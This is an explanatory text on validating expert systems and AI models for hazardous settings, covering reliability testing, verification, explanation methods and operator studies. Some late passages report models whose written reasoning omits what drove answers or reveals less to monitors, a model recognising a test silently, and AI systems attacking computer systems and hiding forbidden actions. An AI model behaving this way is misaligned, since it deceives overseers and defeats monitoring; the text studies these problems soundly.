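
A rule can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If somebody types the wrong pressure threshold into Rule 1, the rule remains consistent with the others. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the rule with its source, so it helps if the developers record a source for each rule, such as a page of the emergency procedures or an interview with a named specialist. The record also shows which rules to change when the plant revises a procedure. Recording sources works well for a system like the one at Kuosheng, whose rules came from written procedures, but less well for knowledge that exists only in a specialist's head.

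Trained models have no good equivalent. The National Academies describe methods that look for the training examples behind a particular output, but these are labour-intensive, and the report lists making them work at scale as an open research problem.

Developers also compared an expert system's advice with that of specialists. MYCIN and the chemotherapy adviser ONCOCIN came reasonably close to the experts at Stanford's medical centre, where both programs were developed. But O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a score such as "90 percent correct" may mean nothing, because it depends on which cases the testers chose. Most of an expert's cases are routine, but the expert is valuable mainly for the non-routine ones.

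They also reject two shortcuts. One is to have the expert who supplied the knowledge sign a statement that the program performs at their level, which is legally convenient but proves little. The other is to have the program take a professional entrance exam. Such exams test breadth and minimum competence, but a program for a dangerous process needs depth in a narrow field. The same objection applies to the exam results that developers report for language models.

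After more than a decade of such work, the IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) still concluded that nobody had fully developed a reliable method for verifying and validating expert systems.

### Sound advice can be unsafe

John Fox, who worked on medical expert systems in London, argued that developers have to show that a system is sound and also, as far as they can, that it is safe. A system is sound if its conclusions follow from its knowledge, but its safety depends on what happens to the patient when somebody acts on those conclusions. Fox expected logic and careful software engineering to deliver soundness, but thought that safety needed its own design methods.

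Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, explains that logic can guarantee that a program reaches only conclusions that follow from its stored medical knowledge, and that it finds all the relevant ones. Logic does not guarantee that the medical knowledge itself is correct.

Lucas gives an example of how a sound program can mislead a doctor. Suppose the doctor enters chest pain and nausea as the patient's complaints. Under a common convention, the program then assumes that the patient has none of the other complaints on its list, including fever. If nobody has taken the patient's temperature, that assumption may be false even though the program's logic is correct. Lucas adds that little is known about when this convention is medically acceptable.

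The three coolant rules would also have been sound at Three Mile Island, but they would have produced no advice there. Soundness in this sense hardly applies to a trained model, because the model contains no statements from which its output could follow.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the demands on it. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need so many failure-free demands that a program with rate *p* would have had at most a 5 percent chance of getting through them:

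(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 demands and the rule gives 30,000. The table applies the rule to each safety integrity level, assuming a simulator can run one emergency an hour, day and night.

| To show that failures are rarer than | Which reaches | Failure-free demands | Time at one an hour |
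|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 30 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |

If the program fails once during the tests, the testers can leave the fault in place and carry on, but they then need about 47,000 demands instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the test demands resemble those in real use. A program that always misses leaks through the top of the pressure tank would pass all 30,000 tests if the testers simulated only broken pipes. If one real leak in five came through the top of the tank, the program would then fail on one demand in five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. They knew of no way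 to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

The count also goes back to zero after a change, because the earlier demands tested a different program. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure.

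The problem is at least as serious for trained models, because retraining can change a model's response to any input. If a supplier updates a model every six months, a plant that tests one demand an hour completes about 4,400 tests before it has to start again. According to the National Academies, most safety standards and regulations already require new tests and a new certificate when a manufacturer changes a system, and regular model updates will force regulators to extend those rules.

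### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft makers often have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also contains many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

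Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. The first is to fix bugs as they are found, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, fixing the first few bugs reduced a program's failures from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

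Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause few failures and removing them helps little. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing improved the program's reliability less than fourfold.

The second way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

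Testing cannot show whether a set of versions is independent enough either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli note that testers could run them for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure. If the testers assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be hundreds of times too low.

These arguments apply to extreme targets. Showing that a shutdown system works on 1,999 demands out of 2,000 takes about 6,000 failure-free tests, which is feasible. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can establish an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, though not one low enough for systems like avionics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4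 software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that testers could now simulate far more demands, but found their basic message still valid. With millions of simulated demands, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor could fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. For the EPR, a newer reactor type proposed for Britain, the limit was one in a billion. At one simulated demand a second, demonstrating the first figure takes about a year of failure-free tests, and the second about 95 years.

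Littlewood and Strigini also objected to a common reading of their work. Some engineers had concluded that regulators should accept evidence of good development practice, since nobody can demonstrate such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that there is little hard evidence of how much those practices help. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do.

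### Inputs unlike the training data

Trained models are harder to test because their developers often do not know which features of the input the models rely on. The National Academies mention a model that was meant to tell bears from dogs but used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. It could score well on any test photographs in which snow appeared behind the bears but not the dogs. Performance can also drop when conditions change. A racing drone controlled by a trained model beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed such drones after small changes to the track. In medicine, a model trained at a university hospital often makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

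One response is to add a detector that warns when an input is unlike the training data. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. A typical detector measures how far the list for a new input is from the lists for the training examples, and warns when the distance exceeds a threshold.

The detector can fail because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. Suppose the tank level always fell together with the pressure in the training data, so the model learned to use the pressure alone. If a cold-water spray in the pressure tank later sticks open, the pressure falls without a leak and the level does not fall. Because the model's numbers hardly reflect the level, they look much like those for a leak. The model then reports a leak, and the detector gives no warning. Developers train on data that are as varied as possible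 to make this less likely, but according to the National Academies, nothing guarantees that the data vary in every way that matters.

If a detector of unfamiliar inputs wrongly flags one familiar reading in 100, and the plant takes a reading every minute, the operators get about 14 false alarms a day. Raising the detector's threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

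Engineers can estimate how many unfamiliar events a detector misses by leaving some kinds of event, such as all pump failures, out of the training data and testing whether the detector flags them. The estimate is reliable only if those events are typical of the unfamiliar events the system will meet, which the National Academies say nobody can check before the system is in use. A detector that flags 95 percent of the omitted events may therefore flag far fewer events of other kinds.

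Developers can also use conformal prediction to measure how uncertain the model is. They run the trained model on, say, 1,000 further examples and find the score that the correct label reaches in 99 percent of them. For each new input, they list every label that reaches this score. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might produce one label, while a blurred one might produce several. The correct label will be on the list about 99 percent of the time, provided that the new inputs come from the same source as the 1,000 examples. This rate is an average over all inputs, so if leaks through the top of the tank make up one case in 200, the list can omit the correct label for every one of them and the overall rate can still be 99 percent.

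### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range. A tiny invented network can show how this works. Its input *x* is the fall in pressure, scaled so that 0 is the smallest fall that counts as an emergency and 1 is the largest possible. Unit A outputs *x*. Unit B outputs *x* − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative. The network's output is 0.3 + A − B, and an alarm sounds if it is above 0. The engineers want to prove that the alarm sounds in every emergency.

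The verification program first calculates a range for each unit. A lies between 0 and 1, and B between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2. This bound is too low to prove that the alarm always sounds, because it combines the lowest A with the highest B, and no single *x* produces both. The program therefore splits the range of *x* in two. For *x* up to 0.5, B is 0 and the output is at least 0.3. For larger *x*, A is at least 0.5 and B at most 0.5, so the output is again at least 0.3. Together, the two cases prove that the alarm always sounds, which no number of tests could do.

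Each further split can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds can produce more than a billion. The National Academies report that, as of the end of 2024, researchers compared the leading methods on small image collections such as MNIST, whose handwritten digits measure 28 by 28 pixels. Even medium-sized networks for small colour photographs were difficult to verify. This left verification "orders of magnitude behind" the best image-recognition models, and the National Academies considered it infeasible to scale existing methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models.

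Size is only part of the problem, because engineers also need a property to prove. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as a formula over pixels. Researchers usually prove instead that the model's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Such a proof is useful against an attacker who manipulates images. The best models still answered little more than 70 percent of a standard test in this area correctly. The proof is less useful against fog or snow, which change a picture in ways that no simple formula describes. Some researchers train a second model to imitate such changes and then prove the property for everything it can produce, but how well the proof covers real fog or snow depends on how accurately the second model imitates them.

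Verification is more promising for a small network that reads a few sensors. Its designers can state a useful property, such as "if the pressure and the tank level both fall faster than these rates, the network reports a leak". The National Academies caution that existing methods fail even on some small networks. A proof also covers only the stated property, and this one would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the level rose. Engineers can instead verify a small conventional program that checks the network's commands.

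### What the National Academies conclude

The National Academies attribute many of these problems to a gap between machine-learning researchers, who mostly try to raise a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of data, and safety engineers, who want a written specification, an analysis of possible failures, and components whose decisions they can trace. The report's central technical finding is that current models fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

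The main proposal is to measure accuracy separately for each scenario in a catalogue, rather than as a single average. For a car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. The developers set an accuracy target for each scenario according to how much harm an error would cause, estimate how many training examples they need to reach it, and collect them. A separate team gathers its own test data and measures the errors in each scenario. Once the system is in use, its operators watch for new situations and send examples back for training.

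The scenario catalogue helps prevent rare events from being neglected, but it requires much more testing. With 200 scenarios and a target of one failure in 1,000 for each, the 3/*p* rule requires 3,000 failure-free tests per scenario, or 600,000 in total, and all of them must be repeated after the model is retrained. The catalogue also depends on people thinking of the right scenarios, which the National Academies consider much easier for a warehouse robot than for a car on public roads.

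The National Academies are even more cautious about large language models. They note that these models invent facts, tell users what they seem to want to hear, and can be deliberately manipulated, and at the end of 2024 they judged them not ready for safety-critical use. Language models have become much more capable since then, but higher average scores do not resolve one part of the objection, which is that nobody can trace or bound what these models do.

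## What explanations by the machine achieve

Even a well-tested dosing AI gives the wrong dose for some patients, and its test results do not show which ones. If the AI also gave its reasons, an oncologist could check the dose for each patient. This is why regulators have asked for explanations, and why developers of expert systems were already building them into their programs in the 1970s.

Explanations serve three purposes that are easy to confuse. They can persuade the operator to follow the AI's advice, expose an error so that the operator rejects the advice, or help investigators find out later why the AI gave it. A fluent paragraph may persuade everybody without exposing any errors. A log of every calculation may be ideal for an investigator but useless to a nurse with one minute to decide.

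### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria were causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. It had several hundred rules and searched them backwards from the conclusion it needed. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism, and to do that it looked for rules about the organism's family, and so on, until it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply.

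Suppose the laboratory has found rod-shaped bacteria that lose a standard violet stain (they are "gram-negative") and can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY, and the program prints the rule it is applying. The rule is for identifying the organism's family, and the stain, shape and oxygen results already meet its other conditions. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.9, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Specialists chose this weight themselves rather than calculating it from patient counts.

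A second WHY moves one step up the chain, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. Asking again leads towards the choice of drugs. HOW moves down the chain, so if the doctor asks how the program concluded that the organism belongs to this family, it names the rule it used. If the doctor then asks how it established one of that rule's conditions, it names the next rule down or reports that the doctor typed in the answer.

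These printouts matched what the program did because they were English translations of the rules it was running. If MYCIN had classified an infection as acquired outside the hospital when the patient had been on the ward for three weeks, a doctor could see the mistake in the printout and correct it immediately. MYCIN's developers used the same printouts to find faulty rules.

### Why a rule trace is not a justification

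William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN's rules into a program for teaching medical students, and *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) explains why the rules were not enough. One of them forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. A student who asks why is shown the rule again. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but nobody had put this reason into the program because the program worked without it. Students need the reason to recognize when the rule ought to be broken, such as when a child has a deadly infection that no other drug can treat and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

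The order of a rule's conditions also contained unwritten knowledge. One rule about meningitis applies to alcoholics over the age of 17. MYCIN checked the conditions in order, so putting the age first kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A reader could not learn from the rule that the order had a purpose.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in slightly too large a dose. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Its explanation routines could answer those who asked how it had calculated a figure, but not one who asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can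 make people more sensitive to the drug.

Programs of that time produced explanations in two ways. For some, programmers wrote an English sentence for each part of the code, and the sentence became wrong if somebody changed the code without updating the text. Others translated their code into English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, the digitalis program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the printout never plainly stated that the patient would get less of the drug. Swartout compares such a program to somebody who bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

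His remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which one program writes the dosing program and keeps a record of its reasons. It works in four steps:

1. Specialists supply a network of causes. Too little potassium in the blood makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a deadly rhythm. So does too much calcium, and so does too much digitalis.
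2. They also supply general principles. One of them is that if a finding and a drug can both cause the same danger, a patient with that finding should get less of the drug.
3. The writing program searches the network for findings that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes a check for each.
4. It stores the principle and the causes behind every check.

When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up this record. It replies that low potassium and digitalis can both cause the dangerous rhythm, so it lowers the dose if potassium is low. It leaves out the bookkeeping, which the principles mark as irrelevant to doctors. If the doctor next asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

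XPLAIN's reasons match its code because both come from the same network. If the network contains a medical error, however, XPLAIN will produce a wrong check and a consistent reason for it. That reason at least gives the doctor a medical claim to dispute, which a factor of 0.67 does not. The main obstacle is building the network, because much of medicine is too poorly understood for even moderately accurate models of cause and effect, as Szolovits and Pauker point out in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*.

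### What physicians wanted and what they used

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, surveyed nearly 150 physicians, many of whom had signed up for a course on computers in medicine. The survey covered which uses of computers the physicians would accept, what effects they expected, and what they would demand of a program that gave advice. Of 15 possible demands, the physicians ranked the program's ability to explain its advice first and never making a wrong diagnosis last.

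The ranking makes sense for doctors who intend to make the final decision themselves, since they can tolerate mistakes they can spot. But this holds only if explanations make mistakes easier to spot, which a survey of opinions cannot test. And people who enrol in a course on medical computing are probably more interested in such programs than most of their colleagues.

MYCIN could explain itself, and it was also good at its task. In a 1979 evaluation, *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had produced each plan. The plans came from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and less experienced doctors. The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the Stanford specialists.

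Even so, no hospital ever used MYCIN on its wards. A doctor had to type the patient's details into a terminal, which could take half an hour. Szolovits and Pauker consider this kind of problem perhaps the greatest limitation of medical expert systems. Hospitals had few usable electronic records, each program required its own format and vocabulary, and using one interrupted the doctor's work. Szolovits and Pauker thought a background connection to the patient's data was even more important than a well-designed screen. The ability to explain advice, which physicians ranked first in the survey, did not make up for the lack of this connection.

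### Which inputs mattered

A trained model has no rules to print, so the usual substitute is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output.

Suppose the dosing AI recommends 100 mg for a typical patient and 50 mg for a patient with weak kidneys and a low blood count. An attribution program assigns part of the 50 mg reduction to each finding by running the model on two more imaginary patients. The model recommends 80 mg for the one with only weak kidneys and 90 mg for the one with only a low blood count.

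| Order in which the program adds the findings | Due to the kidneys | Due to the blood count |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys first | 100 − 80 = 20 mg | 80 − 50 = 30 mg |
| Blood count first | 90 − 50 = 40 mg | 100 − 90 = 10 mg |
| Average | 30 mg | 20 mg |

The averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the whole difference, here 50 mg. An oncologist who knows that the patient's kidneys are healthy can tell from the 30 mg that something is wrong. But the scores don't show that the two findings together reduce the dose by 20 mg more than they would separately. They also give no medical reason for the reduction, the same gap Clancey found in MYCIN.

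The calculation describes the model correctly if the program can try every combination of inputs. With dozens of inputs there are too many combinations, so the program tries a sample and estimates the rest. Some combinations also describe patients who could not exist, and the model's output for them may mean very little.

For pictures, the equivalent is a saliency map, which colours the parts of an X-ray or scan that most affected the output. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Even a correct map shows only where the evidence lies, and it might colour the same patch of lung for pneumonia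 as for heart failure.

### Similar cases and altered cases

An AI can also support its advice with examples, such as earlier patients whom the model represents in much the same way as the current one. With the model that took snow as a sign of a bear, the similar pictures would all show snow, and the user could guess what went wrong. However, most models do not use stored cases to calculate an output, so a convincing set of earlier patients does not prove that the advice came from the features they share. Examples reflect the calculation more closely in models designed to decide by comparing each input with stored cases.

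Another approach is to alter the input until the output changes. A second program might edit a chest X-ray until the model no longer reports pneumonia, and the doctor then compares the two pictures. Anyone can run the model again to confirm that the edit changes its output. But if the program changed several things at once, the doctor still can't tell which of them mattered.

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test of explanations on 118 people who were not medical experts. Those shown altered images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those shown either of two kinds of attribution map. However, trust and satisfaction measure how persuasive an explanation is. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated a type of saliency map as easy to understand and trustworthy, but a survey cannot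 show whether the maps improved diagnoses. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, or 16 percent, to have a low risk of bias.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write medical reasons much like XPLAIN's without deriving them from a network of causes. If it writes its reasoning before the answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. If somebody asks for the reasons afterwards, the model produces text that fits the answer it has already given.

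Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer includes what determined that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning included the hint in only 25 percent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

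Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model's explanation can still expose an error. If the model writes that the patient's kidneys are normal and the chart shows otherwise, the oncologist has good reason to reject the dose, whether or not that statement influenced it. But even if every statement is medically correct, the dose may have come from something the explanation leaves out.

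### Translating the model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers have begun to translate these into words, which could reveal considerations that the model's own text omits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into an English description. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

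The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, and a description can contain a false detail that hardly affects the reconstruction. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three models they measured. They also used such descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test, although this did not appear in its written output, and other methods supported these findings.

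A related tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This version discards groups of activations that gave poor readings, which accounts for much of the improvement, and it also filters out spurious words. They call these results preliminary.

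Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A hospital would also have trouble using them on its own, because it would need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents out a model over the internet does not normally provide.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

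To test whether explanations expose errors, researchers have to give people wrong advice and explain it to only some of them. A University of Michigan team did this in a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. For some patients, participants saw advice from a deliberately biased AI model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw the AI's explanation, a coloured map on the X-ray.

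Without AI, the participants were right 73 percent of the time.

| AI model | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the study's first author, Sarah Jabbour, points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. When the explanation is a coloured patch on an X-ray, they have to work out much of this themselves.

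Saliency maps also added little for specialists. In an experiment described in the 2026 review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

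Written explanations have produced the most encouraging result so far, though it can be interpreted in different ways. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and asked them to type in a diagnosis. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the last saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

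| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

In the last two columns, the explanation was as correct or as wrong as the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. "Followed" means only that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, so some radiologists may have made the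 same mistake on their own.

Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct. The reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They point out that this second comparison leaves out cases in which the AI's support made more of a difference.

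The experiment also shows why a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that people are catching the AI's errors. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups of radiologists. If an operator is right 70 percent of the time and an AI 80 percent, an explanation that persuades the operator to follow all of the AI's advice will raise the operator's accuracy to 80 percent, even though the operator no longer catches any of the AI's errors. For a hazardous process, the rate at which people follow wrong advice is therefore more informative than their overall accuracy.

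The list of five diagnoses did badly on that measure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. Such lists are standard in medicine, so a hospital could easily choose this format because it is familiar.

Asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to evaluate it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment on treating sepsis, intensive-care doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions that came with explanations. In the radiology experiment, too, all three groups found the AI about equally helpful, despite the large differences in the table.

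A more direct test is to replace the explanation with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports such a test on ten cases. The study's AI recommends an insulin dose and lists how much each fact about the patient contributed. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the facts, had experts check that the result was implausible, and showed it to clinicians without telling them it had been shuffled. The clinicians had already chosen a dose on their own, and again after seeing the AI's dose without reasons. If clinicians are as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not checking the reasons. A hospital could run the same test on its own staff before relying on them to catch the AI's errors.

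### Explaining a diagnosis to reactor operators

Developers of diagnostic tools for nuclear plants use some of the same methods. *A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park et al., 2022) combines a trained model that names the fault with Shapley values, which score how much each sensor reading contributed to the diagnosis. Such scores could help with the model that had learned to recognise leaks by pressure alone. If it mistook a stuck-open water spray for a leak, the operator would see a high score for pressure and a score near zero for the tank level. An experienced operator might then check the level and realise that there is no leak, but would first have to notice, during an emergency, that the level had barely contributed to the diagnosis.

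*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a system that separates diagnosis from explanation. A diagnostic program compares sensor readings with the laws of physics. For example, if 100 kilograms of coolant enter a pipe each second and only 92 leave, either the pipe is leaking or a flow meter is wrong, and other readings may show which. A language model then explains the program's results in plain English and answers the operator's questions. The researchers demonstrated the system on a molten-salt test facility.

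As in XPLAIN, the reasons come from the knowledge that produced the diagnosis. The language model can still misstate them, so a cautious designer would show the diagnostic program's findings next to the text. Neither project tested whether crews reject more wrong diagnoses when they are given explanations, so the best evidence on that question still comes from medicine.

### Explanations after an accident

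Investigators have more time than operators, so they can use methods that would be too slow or too unreliable in a control room. They can enter the same facts into an expert system again and follow the same rules to the same advice. To repeat a trained model's output, they need the exact version that was running and the exact inputs. Even then, a language model may answer differently, because it usually chooses its words partly at random.

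Lindsey reports a growing need for such investigations because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what happened inside the model when it acted and which features of the situation led to the action. They can change one feature, run the model many times, and see whether the action becomes rarer. Translated activations are useful here even if some are wrong, because they help investigators choose what to change next.

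The hospital would have to store the dosing AI's model version, every input with its time, the recommendation, and any changes the oncologist made. If a patient received an overdose because the AI had used last week's blood count, investigators could find the cause from the date on that count, even if the model's account of its reasoning left it out.

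## Expert systems in control rooms and on ships

Reactor operators and ships' officers worked with expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas no hospital used MYCIN on its wards. Most of these operators and officers used the programs in simulators, where researchers could stage the same accident with and without the program. The officers of one oil tanker used an expert system at sea for two years. The programs helped with some tasks and made no measurable difference to others, and in emergencies they sometimes slowed people down.

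### The response tree

In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid a government laboratory in Idaho to test new displays for control rooms. One of them was the response tree, a computer aid for finding a working route for cooling water when pumps, valves or power supplies have failed. Suppose a plant can draw water from either of two tanks, through either of two pumps and either of two valves, which makes eight possible routes. If one pump breaks and one valve loses power, only two routes remain, one from each tank. An operator can work this out without help, but has to check every component while the reactor heats up.

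*Response tree evaluation* reports a 1983 experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to line up a piping system, inject coolant and stop the temperature rise in a simulated reactor. They did no better with the expert system than without it.

An experiment of this size can miss a moderate benefit. If 14 operators had the aid and 14 did not, the researchers would have had a good chance of noticing an improvement only if it was at least about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average operator and one just inside the top sixth.

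The laboratory continued this work. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984) describes a prototype that assesses the reactor's state after an accident and recommends corrective actions on colour displays with a touch panel. A second *Response tree evaluation* (1985) covers another controlled experiment with trained operators, which tested an enhanced version called the automated response tree. The researchers intended the two experiments as a basis for guidelines on designing and testing such aids.

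Another experiment at the same laboratory suggests one reason an aid might not help. Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, had operators from a test reactor handle six simulated faults, including a burst steam generator tube and a valve stuck open. All the operators used the same touch-screen control panel, and some also had a second screen that summarised the plant's safety as bars, meters, a star or a map of pressure and temperature. The researchers measured how far the important readings drifted, how long they stayed out of tolerance, and how closely the operators' actions followed a correct path.

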